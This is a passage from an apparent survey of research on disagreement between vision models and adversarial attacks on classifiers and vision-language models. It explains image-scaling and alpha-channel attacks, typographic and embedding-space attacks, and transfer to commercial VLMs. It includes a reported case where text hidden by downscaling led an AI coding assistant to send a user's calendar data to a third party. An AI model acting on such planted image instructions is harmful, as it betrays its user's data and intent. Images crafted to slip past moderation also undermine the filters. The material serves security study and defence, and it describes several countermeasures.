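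ABS predicted people's ratings best. The next three were the simpler generative model, a model that classifies by reconstructing the picture, and one of the two adversarially trained models. The other five models, all discriminative, did significantly worse. The average of the other participants' ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

The images suggest why. Those that made two discriminative models disagree usually meant nothing to people, even when one model confidently classified the image as a 7 and the other as a 3. When a discriminative model disagreed with a generative or reconstruction-based one, people almost always recognized a digit, and it matched the generative or reconstruction-based model's classification.

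Golan and colleagues tested several other explanations for ABS's success. Giving a discriminative model a separate network for each digit did not make it more like people, and classifying digits with features learned from ImageNet photographs did not do as well as ABS. ABS still did best when the synthesis started from real digits instead of noise.

#### Small photographs

The second experiment used seven models for the CIFAR-10 photographs. ABS reportedly does not scale to these images, so the researchers included the Joint Energy Model, a hybrid trained both to label images correctly and to estimate how likely they are to occur. Sixty people took part, in two groups of 30. Each group rated 60 ordinary photographs and its own set of 420 controversial images.

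The hybrid predicted people's ratings best overall, followed by the two adversarially trained models. The simpler generative model, which had done well on digits, came last. A discriminative model with the same network design as the hybrid predicted the ratings less well. The two were trained differently, although the hybrid also refined its internal representation of each picture before producing an output. This result agrees with the evidence in the previous section that training method matters at least as much as design.

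The overall ranking did not hold for every type of image, however. On the controversial images alone, the hybrid was not significantly better than the adversarially trained models. On ordinary photographs, the best predictor was a discriminative network pretrained on ImageNet. In the digit experiment, too, the discriminative models predicted people's ratings of ordinary digits better than the generative models did.

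Golan and colleagues also tested only one trained copy of each model. Since Khan and colleagues could separate copies that differed only in their starting weights, some of the disagreement between two designs may come from the copies tested rather than the designs. The method is hard to scale because the number of ordered class pairs for every two models rises from 90 with ten classes to 999,000 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

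### Model metamers

A model can also treat two images as the same when people see no resemblance between them. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues studied such images, which they call model metamers, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). The name comes from research on human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people cannot tell apart.

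To make a model metamer, the researchers record how one layer of a network responds to a photograph. They then start from random noise and adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same response. Later layers receive only this layer's output, so they also respond similarly to both pictures, and the network assigns both to the same class. The researchers kept a metamer only if its class matched the photograph's and the responses to the two were much more alike than the responses to two randomly chosen training pictures.

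A linear model shows why such images must exist. If it turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 class scores, there are at least 149,528 independent ways to change the picture without changing any score. Discarding some information is useful, since a model should still recognize a dog when the light changes. The experiment tests whether people also ignore the differences that a network ignores.

Feather and colleagues first tested five standard networks trained on ImageNet. They asked 22 people to sort photographs and metamers into 16 categories. People recognized metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell at later layers, and at the last ones it was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. The networks still classified these metamers as reliably as the photographs. Recognition also declined at late layers when another 21 people took the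 same test with metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets, including two CLIP encoders.

Neither training without labels nor training networks to rely more on shape than on texture solved the problem. Adversarial training helped in every version the researchers tried, although people still recognized late-layer metamers less well than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not help.

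Adversarial training made models' metamers easier for people to recognize, but the models' resistance to perturbed images does not seem to be the reason. Across 26 vision models, resistance and human recognition of metamers had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because of the gap between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

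Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted perturbed images equally well. One blurs its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with filters modeled on the first visual area of the brain. People recognized the metamers of the blurring version much more often. An unrecognizable metamer shows that a model ignores something people need, which is a different fault from reacting to perturbations people ignore, so correcting one may not correct the other.

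When the researchers showed 28 other vision models late-layer metamers from ResNet50, a standard network, those models generally could not classify them either. Across 219 layers of different vision models, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 or higher between the share of metamers that people recognized and the share that other models recognized. A standard network therefore differs from other networks in many of the same ways it differs from people.

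This is compatible with transfer because the test for metamers is stricter. A perturbed image usually counts as transferring if the second model makes any mistake, whereas a metamer passes only if the second model gives one particular answer. Perturbed images do not always pass the stricter test either. Khan and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which an image that fooled two systems did not always lead them to the same wrong class.

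People might have individual blind spots of the same kind. Feather and colleagues could not test this directly, because their method needs access to a system's internal responses. They argue that such blind spots are not inevitable in recognition, since changes to training and design reduced them in networks. *MAME*, a later study, uses feedback from human viewers to explore metamers.

### From strange images to ordinary ones

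Controversial stimuli and late-layer metamers often look like noise, and few people would upload such images or ask a model about them. Golan and colleagues defend these images as a severe test. A model with many adjustable weights can learn to match people's labels on familiar kinds of pictures while using quite different evidence, and only unfamiliar pictures reveal the difference.

That is a good argument against treating a network as a model of human vision, but it gives little evidence of how often two networks disagree in ordinary use. Feather and colleagues note that networks often match human judgments well on natural images and sounds. They find it unsurprising that networks with similar results on natural images differ on unnatural ones, because training selects one of many functions that fit the training data.

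Meaningless images also make human answers hard to interpret. If one model labels an image a 7 and another labels it a 3, but people see neither digit, their ratings are evidence against both models and do little to show which is closer to human vision. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) makes this criticism of several earlier studies, including those of Golan and Feather, and reports that images made with previous methods often led to nearly random answers. Its method uses a diffusion model to keep synthesized digits close to real handwriting. The criticism does not apply to all of Golan and colleagues' images, because people could read most of the ones on which a discriminative and a generative digit model disagreed.

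#### Searching with an image generator

An image generator can restrict the search to pictures that look natural. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, did this with Stable Diffusion. They used a version of the generation process that adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the picture depends only on that noise and on the numbers that encode the text instruction. They could then trace how each of these inputs affects a classifier's answer, and adjust the inputs instead of the pixels. For two classifiers f and g and a class y, they maximized

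p_f(y | image) − p_g(y | image)

This difference is large when f is confident of class y and g is not. Unlike the score of Golan and colleagues, it does not require g to be confident of another class, so some of the resulting images may reflect g's uncertainty more than a disagreement between the two models.

One comparison was between a CLIP model and ConvNeXt, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The CLIP model chooses the class whose name has the text embedding most similar to the image's embedding. The search found that the CLIP model classified plain waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge", and a spoon lying on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". It also chose "space bar", the name of a keyboard key, for pictures of outer space containing the words "space bar".

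Augustin and colleagues then searched LAION-5B, a large collection of internet images, for similar real pictures and found the same errors. This check matters more than the realism of the generated images because it shows that the disagreement also occurs on pictures nobody designed to cause it.

Augustin and colleagues also compared an adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one of the same design. The search produced images of objects with their usual shapes but smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The adversarially trained model still recognized the objects, while the ordinary one gave the correct class no probability. In another pair, one model labeled empty wine glasses "goblet" and the other "red wine". The researchers count both answers as wrong, so models can disagree without either being right.

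Generated images could still be a poor test if classifiers responded to them abnormally. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) checked this with four ImageNet classifiers, using 50 classes and 50 generated images per class. The classifiers responded slightly more strongly to generated images than to photographs of the same class, but the responses overlapped heavily. This supports using ordinary generated images, but a search for disagreement selects unusual ones, so its results still need to be checked against photographs.

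DiG-IN needs access to the inner workings of both classifiers, which companies seldom give. Aghababaeyan and colleagues designed DiffGAN to need only the models' outputs. It uses a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture. A genetic algorithm repeatedly selects and recombines the lists whose pictures cause the most disagreement, while also favoring variety. They tested eight pairs of classifiers, each pair with similar accuracy, on two standard image sets. Within the same testing budget, DiffGAN found about four times as many images that made the models disagree as DRfuzz, an earlier method that alters existing pictures.

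These disagreements can also help decide which model to trust. Aghababaeyan and colleagues trained another model to predict which of two classifiers would do better on each picture. Its choices were more accurate when it learned from DiffGAN's images than from DRfuzz's. For a platform that runs two classifiers, such a selector could be more useful than a vote, because the vote is tied whenever the classifiers disagree.

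Both searches compare models that choose from a fixed list of classes. VLMs answer in sentences, so a search would need a reliable way to tell whether two descriptions conflict or merely mention different parts of a scene. The CLIP errors also don't necessarily carry over to VLMs that use a CLIP-trained encoder. Augustin and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to how CLIP compares an image with a class name, a comparison that VLMs do not make. An elaborate search may not be necessary for current VLMs, since their errors already differ widely on images that nobody designed to separate them, such as animals drawn in typed symbols.

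## 2019 to 2025: differences that arise when software resizes or flattens an image

Two copies of the same model can also disagree about a file, because other software processes the file before the model receives it. That software may shrink the picture, drop its transparency layer or convert its colors, and each step can change what the picture shows. Conversion to grayscale, for example, usually replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted sum:

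0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Pure red (255, 0, 0) and a medium green (0, 130, 0) both convert to a gray value of about 76, so green lettering on a red sign disappears before the image reaches the model.

When software resizes or flattens an image before a model receives it, the model may describe its input correctly and still contradict what a person sees in the file. Adversarial training therefore does not solve the problem. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that attacks on the resizing step would work even on a network that resisted all perturbed images, because the resized picture is a perfect example of the wrong class.

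### Aliasing

When software shrinks a picture by a factor of 4 in each direction, the simplest method, nearest-neighbor sampling, keeps one pixel from each 4-by-4 block and discards the other 15. In the 12-by-12 picture below, # is a black pixel and a dot is a white one. In this example, the software keeps the top-left pixel of each block.

```
# . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
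. . . . . . . . . . . .
# . . . . . . . . . . .        # . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .   →    # . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .        # # #
. . . . . . . . . . . .
# . . . # . . . # . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
```

Five black pixels in a 144-pixel image look like specks of dirt. When software shrinks the image to nine pixels and keeps those five, they form the letter L.

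This effect is called aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the smaller picture reappears in it as a coarser one. The specks in the lowest marked row repeat three times across the picture, but a row of three pixels can show at most 1.5 repeats, so the specks appear as a solid line. Shrinking acts as a low-pass filter only if the software averages neighboring pixels before discarding any.

Averaging turns a block of one black and 15 white pixels into a single pixel at about 94% of full brightness, so the L almost vanishes. To get a black L, someone would have to blacken all 16 pixels in each of the five blocks, which would make the letter obvious in the large picture too.

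Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived a limit on the share r of pixels that affect the result. If the software shrinks a picture by β in each direction and combines pixels across a width of σ, then

r ≤ σ² / β²

Nearest-neighbor sampling has σ = 1, so 1/16 of the pixels affect the resized image at β = 4. Bilinear resizing, a weighted average of nearby pixels, often has σ = 2, so the share is 1/4 at β = 4 and 1/25 at β = 10. The share falls as the software shrinks the picture more.

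### Tests on classifiers and cloud services

A preprint called *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described how to exploit this effect, and Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated it. They started from a picture S for people to see and a smaller picture T for the model to receive, and looked for the smallest change Δ to S that makes the resized result match T:

minimize |Δ|² such that scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

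Resizing only adds up pixel values with fixed weights, so standard optimization software can find an image that will look different after it is resized. The calculation requires the resizing method and the target size, but no information about the model.

Xiao and colleagues first tested Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three widely used packages for building neural networks, and found that the default resizing method in each was vulnerable. In one example, people saw a sheep, while the classifier received an image of a wolf and labeled it "White Wolf".

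They then tested commercial image recognition services from Baidu, Aliyun, Tencent and Microsoft Azure. These services do not disclose how they resize pictures, so the researchers inferred the method from their answers to test images. They altered 935 photographs, none of sheep or similar animals, so that each would shrink to a picture of a sheep. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for all 935. Azure tagged more than 60% as "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

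Someone can also use the mismatch to get a picture past a filter. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) points out that people may see restricted content in a file that the machine marks as benign. Xiao and colleagues also named content moderation as a possible target, but they tested general image recognition services, so their figures do not measure how often a moderation classifier would fail.

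### Why identical models disagree

The effect of an altered picture depends on which pixels the software keeps. Suppose two platforms run the same model and both use nearest-neighbor sampling. One shrinks an 896-pixel picture to 224 pixels, keeping every fourth row and column. The other shrinks it to 256 pixels and then crops the edges, which is also common practice. The second platform's resizing keeps columns 0, 3, 7, 10, 14 and so on, only a quarter of which are multiples of four. The same holds for rows, so only about one pixel in 16 of the resulting picture belongs to the image meant for the first platform. The model may classify the picture as a wolf on the first platform and a sheep on the second.

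Two programs can shrink an image to the same size and produce different results. In the grid above, software that kept the third pixel of each row and column in a block, instead of the first, would produce a blank white square. Even methods with the same name may work differently. Quiring and colleagues read the code of three imaging libraries and found that bilinear resizing in OpenCV and TensorFlow always used a window 2 pixels wide, while Pillow widened the window in proportion to the shrinking. When an image is reduced to a quarter of its width and height, OpenCV and TensorFlow combine at most four pixels into each new one, and Pillow combines up to 64. Caffe used OpenCV and PyTorch used Pillow, so moving a model between them could change its input.

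Resizing can also change what people see. When Xiao and colleagues displayed one altered file at reduced size in several web browsers, the browsers did not all show the same picture. Ordinary photographs are much less sensitive to how they are resized. When Quiring and colleagues shrank such photographs by different ratios, a classifier's answers changed only slightly.

### Better filters and their limits

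Quiring and colleagues tested how well different resizing methods resist these attacks, using 600 pairs of ImageNet photographs and the VGG19 classifier. Almost every attack produced the intended label, even with Pillow's wider filters. An attack also has to escape human notice, so the researchers showed examples to 36 people. The participants missed most of the hidden pictures with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the ratio exceeded 5, but they always noticed them with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. Pillow's nearest-neighbor method did not provide this protection.

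Area averaging, which gives every pixel in a block equal weight, did even better. The researchers designed new attacks against it, which still changed the classifier's answer every time, but the attacks overwrote so much of the original photograph that the hidden picture was always visible.

Averaging takes more time and can blur details a model needs. It also leaves faint traces of an attack, which may be enough to cause a wrong label, though not the one the attacker wanted. Quiring and colleagues therefore proposed a repair step for systems that keep a vulnerable resizing method. It finds the pixels the resizer will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbors, excluding other pixels the resizer will use. The repair stopped all the existing attacks they tried, restored the original label for at least 99.6% of the altered images, and took about a tenth as long as running the classifier.

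These remedies prevent a false picture from appearing, but they cannot keep everything a person sees. If software averages two neighboring pixels, making one lighter and the other darker by the same amount leaves the result unchanged. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used this cancellation to make pairs of images that have different correct answers but become identical, bit for bit, after resizing. No model can then tell them apart, however well it reasons. In one pair, a math problem showed three marks in one version and two in the other. They built 45 pairs for the preprocessing of three VLMs, compared the models' outputs for 18 of them, and found no differences.

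Such pairs are also possible with averaging filters, but they should rarely occur by accident because natural images are seldom a suitable size. Cakiroglu and colleagues resized 200 benchmark images to fit, and even then only eight produced a pair with clearly legible marks.

Ordinary loss of detail is more common. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) distinguishes systems that resize every picture to one fixed size from those that adapt to the size of the upload. Adaptive systems lose less detail, but *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) notes that models such as Pixtral and the Qwen family also shrink or crop a picture if it would need more visual tokens than they allow. Small print in a large screenshot can therefore be readable to the user but missing from the model's input.

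Good filtering also doesn't remove a word that is part of a scene's coarse layout. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated 300 textured scenes containing hidden text and tested four commercial VLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an average of 58.75% of cases, a model missed the text at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it when the researchers shrank the picture to 64 by 64. Some researchers shrink pictures deliberately to reveal hidden content, as in *SemVink* (2025).

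The effect fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels and 6.85% at 224, so it matters mainly where software shrinks images drastically. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that checks whether a model reads an image the same way at several sizes. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attack took the detector into account. It rejected none of the harmless comparison images.

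### Transparency

Some image formats, including PNG, store a fourth number for each pixel besides red, green and blue. This alpha value gives the pixel's opacity, from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for fully opaque. A program that displays the picture blends it with a background:

shown = α · stored + (1 − α) · background

Flattening a file means doing this blending once and saving the result without the alpha values. Many vision systems instead drop the alpha values and use the stored colors as they are. Take a gray pixel with a stored brightness of 0.40 and an opacity of 0.25, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

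| What the software does | Resulting brightness |
|---|---|
| Drops the alpha value | 0.40 |
| Blends with white, as most web browsers do | 0.85 |
| Blends with medium gray, as Preview on a Mac does | 0.54 |
| Blends with dark gray, as Photos on Windows 10 does | 0.29 |
| Blends with black | 0.10 |

Flattening can go wrong without any attacker. A black logo on a transparent background may also have black stored in its transparent pixels, so software that drops the alpha values gives the model a solid black rectangle.

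Because stored brightness and opacity can vary separately, one file can also contain two different grayscale pictures. In *AlphaDog*, Xia and Chen (2025) examined 100 image recognition systems, 80 open-source and 20 commercial. Ninety-eight dropped the opacity (alpha) values, and the other two, both from Google, blended in a background. Xia and Chen made 6,500 two-picture files, including some designed for systems that blend, and reported that every system read the intended picture whenever it accepted the file format. ChatGPT read a speed limit of 75 on a sign where people saw 20. They had told Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which replied that they were addressing the problem, so some of these systems may have changed since.

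The method works only in gray areas of an image, because one alpha value applies to all three color channels and cannot change the balance between them. It also depends on the background against which the image is displayed. In a study, all 20 participants recognized the picture meant for people and noticed nothing odd. For gray backgrounds, Xia and Chen rely on a calculation that the mean squared difference from the intended picture stayed below 0.08. That limit is fairly loose, since it allows a typical difference of 28% of the brightness range. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the approach to video.

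Flattening every upload onto a white background before the model receives it would make the model's input match what most browsers show. But a person whose program uses a gray or black background could still see something different. A platform can avoid this by flattening each file once, when it arrives, and giving the same copy to the model and to its users. Stickers and logos would then lose their transparency, so a platform that needs transparency would have to check files another way.

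Xia and Chen propose such a check. Blending with a white background can only lighten a pixel, so the picture people see must be lighter throughout than the stored one. Their detector blends a file with each of 256 shades of gray and flags it if the brightness values of any result hardly overlap with the stored ones. It classified 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 altered images without error, but they do not report how many of the ordinary images used transparency. A drawing in thin black lines whose transparent pixels are also stored as black would probably be flagged wrongly, because on a white background only its lines would stay black.

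### Showing users what the model received

Resizing became a larger risk once models could act on what they read. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, the security company Trail of Bits (2025) worked out how several products shrank pictures, then demonstrated image-scaling attacks on them. The products included Google's Gemini app on the web, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an AI agent. In a test with Gemini CLI, a command-line tool, text that appeared only in the shrunken picture led the assistant to send a user's calendar data to someone else. The tool was connected to other services under a default setting that approved actions without asking the user. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the attacks work.

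Users had little chance of noticing, because Gemini CLI offered no preview and Vertex AI Studio, Google's developer platform, displayed the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one. Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and to show users the exact input the model receives if the software does transform an image.

A preview helps only if someone looks at it, which is unlikely when an agent collects pictures on its own or a platform screens millions of uploads. Trail of Bits therefore considers it more important to require the user's explicit approval before text in a picture can start a sensitive action. This limits the damage an assistant can do, but it does not help a moderation classifier, which only outputs a label.

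## 2021 to 2026: altered images and models that link pictures with words

A handwritten note in a photograph can change what a model reports, even when the software passes the picture on intact. For *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) put wrong labels on everyday objects and showed photographs of them to CLIP, a model trained to match internet images with their accompanying text. CLIP often identified the object as whatever the label said. The Decoder reported that it classified an apple with a note reading "iPod" as an iPod. The method requires no access to the model and no computation, and OpenAI, which developed CLIP, pointed out that pen and paper are enough.

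The finding came from a study of individual neurons in CLIP. Some of them respond to one subject in any form. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic drawings of him and the written word "spider". Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Such a neuron produces much the same signal for an object as for a word, so a word can stand in for the object.

The researchers measured the effect by pasting a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed 7 to 8% of the pixels. CLIP classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly without the added text. When the word was "trash", it classified 95.4% of them as waste containers. With "shark" it classified 62.2% as great white sharks, with "meow" 46.5% as Siamese cats, and with "$$$" 36.4% as piggy banks. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so a word picked at random would probably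 fool CLIP less often.

Such conflicts also affect people. In the Stroop effect, they are slower and make more mistakes when they name the color of a word that spells a different color. CLIP made many errors on the same test, and unlike people, it cannot take more time over a hard case.

### Written labels and current models

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photographs of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. For comparison, they made a copy of each photograph in which they covered the writing with the note's own color. Each model had to choose between the object and the word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. VLMs varied widely:

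| Model | Correct without the word | Correct with the word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models in the table use the encoder in the first row, so something after the encoder must make up for part of its weakness. Westerhoff and colleagues credit larger language models, but the evidence is uneven. The 13B version of LLaVA did no better than the 7B version, and Gemma 3 12B did worse than Gemma 3 4B. Training data also matters, since one CLIP design scored from 68.4% to 91.8% depending on which of ten image collections it was trained on.

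Sticky notes now rarely fool the strongest models, but better-chosen text still can. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, found that GPT-4.1-mini answered correctly on 99.1% of the sticky-note photographs, 86.8% of pictures with misleading text placed to suit the scene, and 54.8% of pictures with misleading text written by a VLM. InternVL3.5-8B, a smaller open model, scored 78.7%, 59.3% and 4.5% on the same three sets. The questions differ across the three sets, and some may be hard even without added text, so the misleading text may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

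Lu and colleagues also tested whether misleading text lowers accuracy through its appearance or its meaning. Two open VLMs averaged 88.9% accuracy on 600 pictures and 57.1% on the same pictures with misleading text added. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or otherwise changing the appearance of the text raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while removing the text or changing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. Text influenced the answer mostly when it was relevant to the question.

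Their defense therefore makes two versions of the picture, replacing any text that might affect the answer with a different unrelated word in each. If the model gives the same answer to both versions, the defense uses that answer. Otherwise, it uses the model's answer to the original picture. The method corrected 68 to 75% of the errors that misleading text had caused and made about 1% of the correct answers wrong. But it can also replace text that the question is about, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 80% of its normal score on ordinary reading tasks. *Dyslexify* (2025) instead suppresses the parts of CLIP that make it sensitive to written words, which requires access to the model's weights.

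### Moving an image in embedding space

A note is at least visible to anyone who looks. Someone with access to an encoder can get a similar result without visible writing, by changing the pixels until the picture's embedding lies close to that of a chosen text. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023), the objective is

minimize over δ: 1 − cos( E_image(x + δ), E_text(y) ), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

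Here x is the original picture, y is the chosen text, and E_image and E_text are the encoders that turn each into an embedding. The calculation uses projected gradient descent, as attacks on classifiers do, but the target can be any sentence rather than one of a fixed list of classes. The attacker also doesn't need to know how the embedding will be used, because every system that relies on the encoder receives the same misleading embedding.

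Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two open encoders that place pictures, text and sound in a single embedding space. They paired 100 ImageNet photographs with random wrong labels. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between an unaltered photograph and its own label was 0.29. After changes of at most one brightness step per pixel value, the average similarity to the wrong label was 0.57, and ImageBind chose that label for 93% of the pictures. With changes of up to 16 steps, the similarity rose to 0.96 and the success rate to 100%. By comparison, ImageBind matched only 67% of the unaltered photographs with the right label.

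CLIP-style training helps explain how an altered picture can be closer to a false text than a photograph is to its true label. Training only requires a matching text to score higher than the others, so a similarity of 0.29 is enough if unrelated texts average 0.09, as they did here. Because 0.29 is far below the maximum of 1, a computed change to a picture can raise its similarity to a false text above that level.

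The altered pictures also misled systems built on ImageBind. An image generator that works from ImageBind embeddings received those of the altered photographs, and a classifier independent of ImageBind assigned 64% of the resulting pictures to the attacker's chosen class. From unaltered photographs, the generator produced a picture of the correct class only 42% of the time. When the classifier was applied directly to the altered photographs, it gave 77% of them their original label and none of them the attacker's.

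In another test, the researchers altered thermal images of streets and pedestrians so that their embeddings moved closer to that of the text "A criminal with a gun". A language model that takes ImageBind embeddings then described something unsafe for about two-thirds of the altered images and none of the originals. A moderation system built on such an encoder could raise false alarms about harmless pictures altered this way, as well as miss harmful pictures.

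Saving the altered pictures as JPEGs, which compresses them, reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. But when Zhang and colleagues allowed for compression while computing the changes, the rates after compression were 88% and 94%. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that uses a generative model to produce several versions of the picture and goes by the consensus among them. This brought the success rate on ImageBind close to zero. Because the attack could be adapted to JPEG compression, there is reason to judge any such defense by pictures computed to get past it.

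Controlling a VLM's description is harder than controlling a model's choice of label, because the VLM writes the description itself. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four small open VLMs using only their vision encoders, which make up 1.6% to 18% of each model. For 1,000 random pairs of photographs, they altered the first photograph to move the encoder's output for it toward the output for the second. A language model then judged whether the VLM's description of the altered photograph matched the second one. With changes of up to about 13 brightness steps, the description was judged to match for 41.2% of the pairs with Granite-Vision but only 2.0% with Phi-3.5-Vision. In one successful case, Granite-Vision described a military tank as an ambulance.

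When any wrong description counted as a success, the attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four models. An attacker with full access to an encoder could therefore easily make a description wrong, but often could not make the model produce a chosen one.

### Results on commercial models

An attacker targeting a closed commercial model has to rely on surrogates. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of how well such images transfer between models. They paired each of 1,000 photographs with a caption written for an unrelated picture, used three CLIP models as surrogates, and limited changes to 16 brightness steps. Their method, SAGA, first concentrates the changes on the parts of the picture that an open VLM weights most heavily, then moves to the next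 most important parts.

Each target model described the altered picture, and another language model, gpt-oss-20b, scored how well the description matched the unrelated caption. A score above 0.5 counted as success. The table compares SAGA with two earlier methods on the seven closed models:

| Target model | SAGA | M-Attack | AnyAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 59% | 44% | 7% |
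| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 36% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43% | 31% | 4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 35% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12% | 9% | 4% |

SAGA's success rate on seven open models ranged from 25% on Gemma 3 4B to 67% on LLaVA-1.5. The exact rates depend on the judge. When Kwak and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash score the descriptions from five of the models, the figures differed, but SAGA still came out ahead.

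Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report much higher success rates on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They cover parts of a picture, observe how a VLM's description changes, and concentrate the pixel changes where the description is easiest to steer. When they used an open VLM for this step and never queried the target, up to 93% of the altered images succeeded. When they queried the target itself, up to 97% did. Judging by their image-quality measure, the typical change to a pixel value was at most about 8 brightness steps.

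These are the study's best results, and its surrogates, which included CLIP-type encoders, an encoder trained on pictures alone and several VLMs, were more varied than those of Kwak and colleagues. The two studies also differ in their target models. For these reasons, their figures do not show which method is better, but together they show that altered images can carry over to recent commercial models at rates far above zero.

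Newer models from the same company often resist these attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both pictures and their captions, using an older image-and-text model as the surrogate, and asked VLMs whether each pair matched. One standard attack succeeded on 69% of the pairs with GPT-4.1 nano and 33% with GPT-5 nano. It succeeded on 69% with GPT-4.1 mini and 47% with GPT-5 mini. OpenAI has not published enough about these models for outsiders to tell whether the improvement came from a new encoder, different training or something else.

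### Why some altered images transfer

Part of the variation comes from whether models share an encoder. Zhang and colleagues used a CLIP model with a transformer image encoder to compute altered pictures. All of them fooled ImageBind, whose image encoder began as a CLIP transformer, but none fooled a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. Pictures computed on the convolutional model fooled AudioCLIP, which was developed from a convolutional CLIP model, 88% of the time and never fooled ImageBind.

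Altered pictures do not always transfer between models, even those with a common origin. The AudioCLIP figure comes from a partly trained version that probably still resembled CLIP closely, and the pictures did not work on the finished version. For another attack, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports success rates of 82% on a CLIP encoder, 52% on a larger relative called EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper describes these values as rounded and preliminary.

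Attacks succeed much more often when they use several surrogates. When Zhang and colleagues computed each picture on both the transformer and the convolutional CLIP model, the success rates were 100% on ImageBind and 90% on the partly trained AudioCLIP. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, a single surrogate gave success rates of 13% or 16% on GPT-4o, two gave 41%, and four gave 45%.

The earlier linear example shows why. In it, a change computed on one model has 0.2 of its full effect on another. Suppose the models partly agree because they share a pattern, and each also has its own random differences. If an attacker has three surrogates and changes each pixel value in the direction that works on most of them, many of the random differences cancel. The effect on a fourth model then rises from 0.2 to 0.28 of the full effect. However many surrogates the attacker uses, it cannot exceed about 0.45.

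Even a modest gain like this can change a model's answer. With changes of two brightness steps, an attack built with one surrogate would raise a model's confidence in "dog" from 5% to 36%, and an attack built with three would raise it to 59%. In the example, each added surrogate would also help less than the one before, as happened with GPT-4o, though the gains on GPT-4o leveled off more abruptly.

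Success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. According to *SGHA-Attack* (2026), pictures altered by up to 16 brightness steps using three CLIP surrogates fooled Claude 3.5 67% of the time but led it to the attacker's chosen target only 26% of the time. The paper's 97% figure for GPT-4o is also a fooling rate, so it is not comparable with the figures of Kwak and colleagues, who required a match with a particular caption.

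Repeated queries can produce pictures that fool commercial encoders even when direct transfer rarely works. Only 3% of Zhang and colleagues' pictures fooled Titan, Amazon's embedding model, directly. When the researchers repeatedly adjusted these pictures based on Titan's responses, 42% of a sample of 50 fooled it. This took an average of about 18,000 queries and cost roughly a dollar per picture. A company could notice so many near-identical queries, whereas a direct transfer attack needs only one.

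### Models trained on pictures and text together

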